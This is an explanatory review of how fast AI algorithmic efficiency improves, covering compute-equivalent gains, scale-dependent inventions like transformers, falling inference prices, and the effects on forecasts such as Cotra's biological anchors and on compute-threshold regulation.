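The models that reach a given score with the least compute are outliers almost by definition. They include models that suit the particular test and models whose compute has been underestimated. Even among models from the same developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

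In the same data, the best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues found that this alone could account for the entire rise in the top score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that models could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with a large yearly algorithmic gain at the frontier on every kind of task.

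### Ho's best guess in 2026

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in the Epoch AI article on the least understood driver of progress. He guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

Ho's 2024 formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this is false and that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower. Ho himself called the objection potentially devastating. Updated data also widened the interval around the threefold yearly estimate to between 1.5 and 64 times.

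He still thought several-fold progress a year was likely, because different approaches supported this. In one comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, though both were trained with the same amount of compute. This result, together with the scores of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

But a rate of tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is strange, because their designs aren't all that different. Ho thought better data explained much of the gain. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add synthetic text written by other models. For this reason he prefers the term "software progress". He also suspected that some new methods save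 more at larger scales, but he wasn't sure that the two explanations together were enough.

### The falling price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* calculates the cost of running language models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. It concentrates on models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

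Among models that anyone can download and host, the price fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to competition, which reduces the profit margins on other models. By this estimate, competition multiplied the yearly fall by about 1.2 in science and 2.5 in mathematics. These factors are residuals, so they could also include better methods that companies kept to themselves.

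Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves about 3.2 for science and 3.3 for mathematics. This divisor seems slightly too high. The paper treats hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI estimate it cites gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 puts the contribution of algorithms at about 3.5-fold for science and 3.6-fold for mathematics.

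The choice of models matters much more. When all downloadable models are included, not just the good-value ones, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware improved faster than that, which leaves no algorithmic progress. The rate also depends on the score, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Earlier estimates that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year used the price per token. Newer models often need many more tokens per answer, so the cost of a task may fall by less than the price per token. For the same reason, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though reaching any fixed score became cheaper.

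Prices can also fall without any reduction in training compute. Small models are cheaper to run, so a developer may train one for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold.

### The estimates side by side

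| Source and measure | Period | Yearly factor | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training compute | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | loss on old text collections |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), training compute | up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) | capability on a combined scale |
| Mertens and colleagues, progress shared by all developers | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | MMLU-Pro score |
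| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest model from a major developer | 2023–2025 | about 6 | 15% on MMLU-Pro |
| Scher, least training compute so far | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | score on a ten-benchmark index |
| Ho's guess (2026), all training compute | recent years | 10 (2–50) | capability in general |
| *The Price of Progress*, price | 2024–2025 | 5.3 and 11.7 | science or mathematics score |
| *The Price of Progress*, without hardware and competition | 2024–2025 | about 3 | science or mathematics score |

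Several of these figures are close to three, which some writers find reassuring. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes the 2024 study, *The Price of Progress* and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as three independent sources with almost the same answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also treats the agreement between training and running costs as a reason to combine them.

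The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's figure is a guess, and the other two cover different years, one for training and the other for running costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, but takes it from a 2024 study, so it isn't a new measurement. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study gives almost the same range, but its data end in 2023, before developers began releasing reasoning models.

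## Whether the gains are the same at every scale of computing

A single efficiency factor is accurate only if a new method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large models. The solver tests gave reason to doubt this, because MapleSat19 was far ahead of a 1996 program on a new machine but barely ahead on an old one. If neural networks behave the same way, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from running a few old methods on more and more hardware.

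Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in 2021 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, where he proposed the two chess matches for measuring software progress. He attributed progress in chess to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Public records let a researcher separate the effect of bigger computers from the other two, but not the effect of better software from that of adaptation. Christiano needed to measure the effect of better software alone to estimate how much a huge increase in software research could achieve. The usual measures of software progress also include some adaptation, and the amount depends on the hardware used for the test.

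### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tried something similar with a neural network. He rebuilt a 1989 design by Yann LeCun and colleagues that reads handwritten digits, then improved it with later methods. The network had only 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 small images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used scaled-down ones from a similar collection.

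His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then changed how the program scores its errors and adjusts its weights, shifted the training pictures by up to a pixel, and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Mistakes fell by about 60%, to 32. Some of the progress since 1989 therefore helps even at the scale of 1989. The improved version needed more computation, however, because it made 80 passes over the training pictures instead of 23.

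After that, Karpathy's other ideas hardly helped. He built a miniature vision transformer with about as many weights and operations as the old design, but couldn't get it to perform as well. He thought residual connections and batch normalisation, two of the ideas credited with the ImageNet gains, matter only in much larger networks. Further large gains would probably have needed a bigger network, and so a bigger computer. This was an informal test of one very small network, but it shows that a method that is a major advance at one scale can be useless at another.

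### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose the error of an old method falls with computation C as C^(−a), the error of a new method falls as C^(−b), and b is larger than a. The two methods are equally good at C = 1. To match the old method at C, the new one needs only C^(a/b), so the saving is

C / C^(a/b) = C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 5/6, the saving is C^(1/6). There is no saving at C = 1, but it grows to about 3-fold at C = 1,000 and 10-fold at C = 1,000,000 without any new inventions. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a published estimate for notable models, the saving grows by 27% a year. A researcher who measured the saving every year would see a smooth exponential trend and might attribute it to a series of new ideas.

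The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed for the same performance. It is a single number only if a and b are equal. Otherwise it depends on C, so anyone who quotes it also has to state the scale.

A ratio of 5/6 is realistic. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) compares two designs for processing speech, the transformer and the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer relates all the steps to each other at once. The exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, a ratio of 0.85. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so anyone who tested only small models would have picked the wrong design for large ones.

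### Taking a modern language model apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for this effect in language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they set out to find which inventions could explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. (The numbers here come from the latest version of the paper. Earlier versions gave different ones.)

They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapping modern components for older ones and comparing the computation needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the savings were small:

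| Modern choice | Older choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| Normalising before each layer | normalising after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW rule for adjusting weights | plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | other common schedules | under 1.05-fold |

The savings also didn't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components at once. If the separate savings had multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times that multiplication predicted. They suggest that old parts work worse in a new system than they did in their original one. Testing the parts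 one at a time therefore exaggerates what each invention contributed.

The size of the shortfall from the prediction depends on how it is measured. Lines fitted through many training runs give 1.33 for the four components and 7.9 for the comparison with the LSTM. Individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, which makes the shortfall much smaller for the four components and larger for the LSTM comparison.

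Some inventions are hard to test in tiny models, so the paper takes rough estimates from other research: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token; about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens; and at most threefold for better training text. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale is about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain is almost 300 times as large.

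### The two changes that grow with scale

To see whether scale could explain this gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can remove, and fitted lines to the rest. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the components invented after 2017 hardly changed the exponent, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed it a lot. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at the harder target of 2.5.

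The other change is in how to divide training computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation for a larger model. Under their formula, a tenfold increase meant about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size. Later researchers attributed the 2020 mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used.

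A mistake like this wastes little compute in small models and a larger share as models grow. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, correcting it makes almost no difference at 10^19 operations, but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. These figures are calculated, and nobody trained pairs of models to check them. They also assume that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

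Gundlach's group then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of weights and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. Better training text and many small inventions might account for the remaining gap to 22,000, which is about 6.5-fold. For somebody still training models with 10^16 operations, the total might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

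### Progress compared with what?

If savings grow with scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays twofold, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. Both comparisons are correct, but the 63% would not tell a laboratory that already uses transformers how much more efficient its next model will be.

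*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies this to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. In its example, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones until 2025. According to the post, if the advantage over LSTMs is ten times as large at the 2025 scale as at the 2018 scale, the estimate would include an extra tenfold gain for those years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

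If the dataset contains enough models of the same size from different years, and the later ones are no better, a fitted formula should avoid this mistake and show no progress. But later models are nearly always larger, which makes the effect of the date hard to separate from the effect of scale. Ho's 2024 formula doesn't allow the saving to vary with scale, so the sevenfold saving that Ho and colleagues credited to the transformer is a single figure for all scales, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their later work with combined benchmarks didn't settle the matter either, because they had too few starting models of different sizes to analyse the effect of scale.

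### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the final set of runs took three days in total on eight chips. The LSTM runs used up to about 10^17 operations, and the fitted lines extend to roughly 100,000 times that number. Even the 29-fold figure seems to need a short extrapolation, because the LSTM line reaches that loss only at about 8 × 10^17 operations.

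Small changes in the slopes greatly change the total over such a wide range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so the claim that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total.

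The gain also depends on which model's budget is fixed. The 3,360-fold figure is how much more computation an LSTM would need to match a transformer-based model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If the LSTM gets that budget instead, the same fitted lines suggest that a retro transformer with a well-balanced budget could match it with roughly a 200th to a 300th of the computation. For the same two designs, fixing the transformer's budget, as in the paper's comparison, gives a gain of about 1,300-fold.

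The LSTMs may also have been badly tuned. Gundlach's group found very little research on how to scale them, whereas people have spent years learning to scale transformers. Better settings might reduce the difference in slopes. Other studies had found that a network's design makes little difference to the exponent. But the speech results, which come from different researchers and a different task, point in the same direction as Gundlach's.

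Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that some inventions help at every scale and others mainly in large models. They classed transformers and mixture-of-experts designs as dependent on scale, and rotary encoding and layer normalisation as independent of it. From published figures for training compute, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed for translation 20- to 50-fold. They also tested small language models of two sizes. The inventions expected to help at every scale gave a combined compute saving of up to 3.5-fold. Those expected to need scale made the smaller model worse than the baseline and the larger one about equal to it. This fits the theory, but these inventions produced no gain at either size, so the tests don't show that the improvement would continue in larger models.

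### Replies in 2026

In Epoch AI's article on the least understood driver of progress, Anson Ho largely accepted Gundlach's argument about scale, but he called the extrapolation heroic and wanted someone to repeat the experiments with larger models. He also noted that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than methods that help only as models grow.

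The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites work that found that filtering the training text helps small models, but that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. If this is right, a test on a small model would exaggerate the benefit of filtering for a large one.

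Gundlach's group may have erred in the other direction on mixture-of-experts designs, for which it assumed a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, both from studies in which the saving grows with scale. The two estimates are badly inconsistent, but either would increase the share of progress that depends on scale.

Forethought also compares the rate of progress with and without growth in computation, using an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold (a halving time of about 7 months) for a laboratory that kept up with the largest training runs, and 155-fold (about 13 months) for one that stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a laboratory that had already switched would have progressed far more slowly than the 13-month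 halving time suggests.

More computation may also make such methods easier to find. Forethought argues that if transformers were still unknown, even a badly built one would be an obvious success at today's scale, while researchers with small computers might test the same idea and reject it. This would support Hanson's suggestion that better hardware drives better algorithms, at least for ideas of this kind.

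If the large gains came from one change of design and one corrected mistake, ordinary year-to-year research has added only modest gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that other improvements to the learning method have added less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, the post splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into four guessed factors: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient code and 8-fold from better data. Because the guesses were chosen to multiply to 600, they show only that slow progress in learning methods is compatible with a large fall in cost.

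### A bias in the published models

Scale can distort the estimates even if every method saves the same proportion at every size. Researchers who fit formulas to published models have to separate the benefit of more training text from the benefit of better algorithms. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how the estimates can be wrong when models with better algorithms also tend to use more text. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β, where β_year is the yearly improvement with the amount of text held constant and β is the improvement from more text. Underestimating β therefore makes the estimated rate too high.

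The fitted β is only about 0.04, well below the value from experiments that vary the amount of text and keep the algorithm fixed. One would expect the fitted value to be too large instead, because companies with the most text probably also have the best algorithms. Whitfill's ninefold reduction in the estimated rate comes from the difference between the fitted and experimental values. Applied to the whole of Ho's 2024 rate, this reduction would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

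A correction this drastic is hard to believe for the whole period, because the switch to transformers alone produced a large gain in direct experiments. The calculation is rough, and the low β could have other causes, such as differences in text quality. But it is a good reason to give more weight to experiments that train old and new methods on the same data, even when the models are small.

### The ImageNet figure again

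The 44-fold gain in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* is a measurement of this kind, but at a single small scale. As in Christiano's first match, the new method only has to match the old one's performance. The gain therefore reflects little adaptation to bigger computers, so it is a fairly clean measure of how much methods improved for a user with the needs of 2012.

OpenAI's study doesn't show how much computation the same methods saved in much larger networks. The saving could be greater, as it was for transformers, or smaller, if some of the designs work best in small networks. The study's second threshold, ResNet-50's accuracy, doesn't settle this, because training ResNet-50 took only about 5.5 times as much computation as training AlexNet. With an exponent ratio of 5/6, the saving would change by only a third over that range. The measured gain at the higher threshold is uncertain by almost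 as much, since it could be eightfold or tenfold.

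## How forecasters have used the measurements

A forecaster who uses one of these rates has to assume that it holds for tasks and years that weren't measured. Estimates now run from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so it also matters how much each conclusion changes across that range.

### From the speed of software to an intelligence explosion

Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. In her measurements, integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year, while satisfiability programs on constant hardware took almost five years to double.

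However, this is the time for a single doubling, and an explosion would presumably involve many. Suppose it means a 1,000-fold improvement, or about ten doublings. With constant research effort, these take 5 to 50 years. If the software does the research itself, and each doubling in its quality also doubles the speed of research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. All ten then take just under twice as long as the first, or about 1 to 10 years. But if each doubling also requires twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel and the total is 5 to 50 years again.

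How strongly research speeds up as software improves matters at least as much as the measured rate of progress. At threefold a year, ten doublings take 6.3 years if research effort stays constant and 15 months if better software speeds up research. At sixtyfold a year, they take 20 months and 4 months, respectively.

Grace warned that research effort would change after human-level AI, but it had also changed in the past. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think rising investment was probably important for sustaining the efficiency gains. They also cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A rate measured while effort grows this quickly overstates the progress that a constant amount of research would produce.

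Grace also hoped that the size of past jumps would show how abrupt an intelligence explosion might be, and whether a small group could gain a lead and keep it. She mostly found smooth trends, which suggest a gradual change. The big jump in integer programming in 1998 complicates this picture, because one company made it by applying publicly available ideas.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by a 25-fold gain in efficiency and concluded that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They used 25 because ShuffleNet v2 held the efficiency record in 2018. Using the 44-fold gain would give 13.2 million, but that gain came with EfficientNet in 2019, after the period had ended.

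On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for only about 20% of the 7.5-million-fold gain. Moore's law would give roughly an eightfold gain over six years, or 13% of the total. The remaining two thirds came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel.

The multiplication assumes that the largest training runs gained as much from better methods as small image-recognition networks did. Hernandez and Brown limited the estimate to systems trained with nearly the most computation used in 2018, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. The 300,000 applies to those systems by definition, but the 25 was still measured on image-recognition networks. They thought 25 was probably too low, because translation had improved faster and the figure leaves out the gains that first made new capabilities possible. They also acknowledged that some progress is specific to one domain, and called the estimate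 more speculative than the rest of their study.

Another problem is that the measurement reverses the definition. Hernandez and Brown define the efficiency gain by how much computation 2012 methods would need to reach 2018 capabilities, with more weights, more data and some tuning but no cleverer ideas. The figure of 25 instead comes from measuring how little computation a 2018 network needs to match AlexNet. If savings grow with scale, the gain by their definition could be much larger than 25.

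A threefold yearly gain would compound to 729-fold over the six years and raise the estimate to about 220 million. A sixtyfold yearly gain would raise it to 1.4 × 10^16, though nobody has measured such a rate for that period. Hernandez and Brown thought people should expect somewhat faster progress in the short term, and perhaps change their long-term expectations a lot if efficiency kept improving at the rate they had measured. They declined to predict whether it would.

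### Cotra's halving times

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the measurements in the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She then combined this estimate with forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. The blog post *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

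The forecast gets its name from the biological comparisons used in the first step. For each comparison, Cotra also chose a halving time for the requirement and a limit on how far better algorithms could reduce it by 2100.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed in 2020 | Halving time | FLOP needed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
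| Network sized by the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Computation in all of evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

All of these halving times are longer than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, quotes Cotra's reasons. She took the 16 months as her main evidence, along with the 13 months for integer programming. She didn't examine Grace's report in detail, because most of it concerned other kinds of software and its results were hard to convert into halving times. Paul Christiano, who knew the report, thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. The short end fits integer programming, but the halving time for satisfiability programs on constant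 hardware was almost five years, well outside that range.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times because both studies covered narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody has trained a transformative AI system, so researchers can only improve image classifiers or language models and hope that the gains carry over. A transformative system might also need separate progress in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

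To see how much the choice matters, take a system that needs 10^30 FLOP today and ignore Cotra's limits. After ten years, it would need:

| Halving time | Total reduction | FLOP needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10-fold | 10^29 |
| 16 months | 181-fold | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 59,000-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 months (sixtyfold a year) | 6 × 10^17-fold | 1.7 × 10^12 |

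Lengthening the halving time from 16 months to 3 years makes the system 18 times as expensive. The last row is absurd because it would make transformative AI about 160,000 times cheaper to train than AlexNet was in 2012, so a sixtyfold yearly gain can't last anything like ten years.

Cotra's limits prevent such results, but at faster rates the forecast reaches those limits sooner, so they determine the result. A 1,000-fold reduction takes 20 years with a halving time of two years, 6.3 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 20 months if it improves sixtyfold a year. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, the total improvement by 2026 is about 730-fold. That is more than Cotra allowed by 2100 for the two lowest requirements, although progress in language models may not carry over fully to transformative AI.

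### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written mostly as an imaginary dialogue. He agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need less hardware as people learn more about how to build it, and that at some point the growing supply of hardware will be enough. But he argued that predicting when requires knowing how knowledge will grow and how much hardware AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and that nobody knows either. He thought biology couldn't provide the answer, because computers and brains use computation so differently. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts.

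Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the forecast was a soft upper bound. He argued that if people can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive known route, somebody will probably have built it by then, either that way or by a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had questioned this in the dialogue because it assumes that the expensive route works. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender for reaching transformative AI.

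As an upper bound, Cotra's results still hold if the halving time is too long, though the bound is later than necessary. However, Cotra also wrote that the most reasonable reading of her results was as a rough central estimate, and a halving time that is too long makes that estimate too late.

The efficiency studies also don't supply the graph that Yudkowsky said was missing. They show how the computation needed for a task fell after somebody had solved it, while he was asking how much computation an unsolved task would need, using methods that might not exist yet.

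### What went wrong with the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra got most of her model right but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%, or threefold. The post relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. By Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Putting these figures into Davidson's model moved its estimate for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

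The post attributes this mistake to the ImageNet study, on the grounds that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task and that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. That explanation is doubtful, because nearly all of the variation in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates came from one extreme threshold. Cotra's own adjustment explains part of the mistake. The unadjusted 16 months would have given 68% a year, closing about 30% of the logarithmic gap between her rate and the threefold rate.

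The new date is not a confirmed correction, because the threefold rate is also an estimate with a wide range and no one has observed AGI arrive. The post says only that 2030 matches "the current vibes". The post's most useful criticism comes from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He objected that entering algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value instead of a range made Cotra's model overconfident.

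### Old capabilities and new ones

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the gap between GPT-3, at about 10^23 FLOP, and AGI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Closing that gap from 2020 takes 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. If actual computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, it takes 5 years, which would have meant AGI in 2025.

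Scher's sixtyfold estimate measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It is a mistake to read this as the rate at which new capabilities arrive, because the leading laboratory has no more advanced model to catch up with. In the discussion of his post, Scher accepted that newer models may be tuned more closely to the benchmarks, which would inflate his estimate.

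The mistake can make forecasts too slow as well as too fast. Someone who knew that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halves every 16 months could estimate when a student could afford the training. They couldn't use that rate to predict when a network would first write a working computer program, because that could depend on a new idea or on much larger training runs.

### Rules based on training compute

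The decline in the compute needed to match old capabilities is often what matters for regulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 if algorithms improve at the upper end of current estimates. They conclude that regulators need rules that can cope with large changes in the resources AI development requires.

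The warning of a 10- to 100-fold reduction is milder than their own figures imply. A reduction of that size over four years requires a rate of only 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year, but the upper end of their range is sixfold a year, which compounds to about 1,300-fold. Over the same period, threefold a year compounds to 81-fold and sixtyfold a year to 13 million-fold.

*The Closing Window* applies the problem to an international agreement that would ban training runs above a compute threshold and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. As efficiency improves, developers could train dangerous models without crossing the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Eventually, developers could train such models on groups of chips too small to monitor. The paper rates this loss of control as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a better method. It argues that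 any agreement meant to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research too.

Suppose a dangerous model currently needs 100 times the permitted amount of compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the model would come within the limit in a little over four years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, that would take about 13 months. According to the paper, training a frontier model may take 100,000 chips. One such chip could train an equally capable model in the same time after 10.5 years at the slower rate, or after less than 3 years at the faster one.

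The right rate also depends on whether the agreement works. The faster rate is more plausible if a dangerous model already exists, because others may be able to train copies on its outputs with less compute. They couldn't do this if the ban had prevented anyone from training such a model. Methods that save compute only in very large runs would also do little for somebody with a small hidden cluster. Sixtyfold a year is therefore a reasonable worst case to plan for, but it probably wouldn't happen under a successful ban.

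### Slower growth in computing

Most forecasts treat algorithms and hardware as separate trends, so algorithms keep improving at the same rate even if computing grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that better algorithms come from computation spent on experiments. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at

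growth of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ is how strongly research speeds up with more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows half as fast, so does efficiency.

They use this to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. The model predicts that it would double every 14 months if all growth in research compute halved. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028, systems would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress would happen after the slowdown begins.

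These dates don't depend on whether algorithms improved threefold or sixtyfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues use only the past ratio of growth in the time horizon to growth in compute, which already includes algorithms' contribution. The yearly factor does affect how much the link between experiments and algorithms matters. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, and that growth rate then halves on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, effective compute still grows at 70% of its old rate, and if they keep improving sixtyfold, at 86%. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the rate falls to 50% in both cases.

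The evidence for that link is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the part of the model about training, but doesn't show that experiments drive algorithmic progress. The time horizon had also been doubling steadily every 7 months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, the two growth rates aren't proportional.

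The model also rules out the explosion that Grace had in mind, because if experiments are the only bottleneck, software that is better at research can't speed up progress without more chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input. A slowdown in computing then holds back progress less if the supply of research labour keeps growing, which it might if AI systems take over the work.
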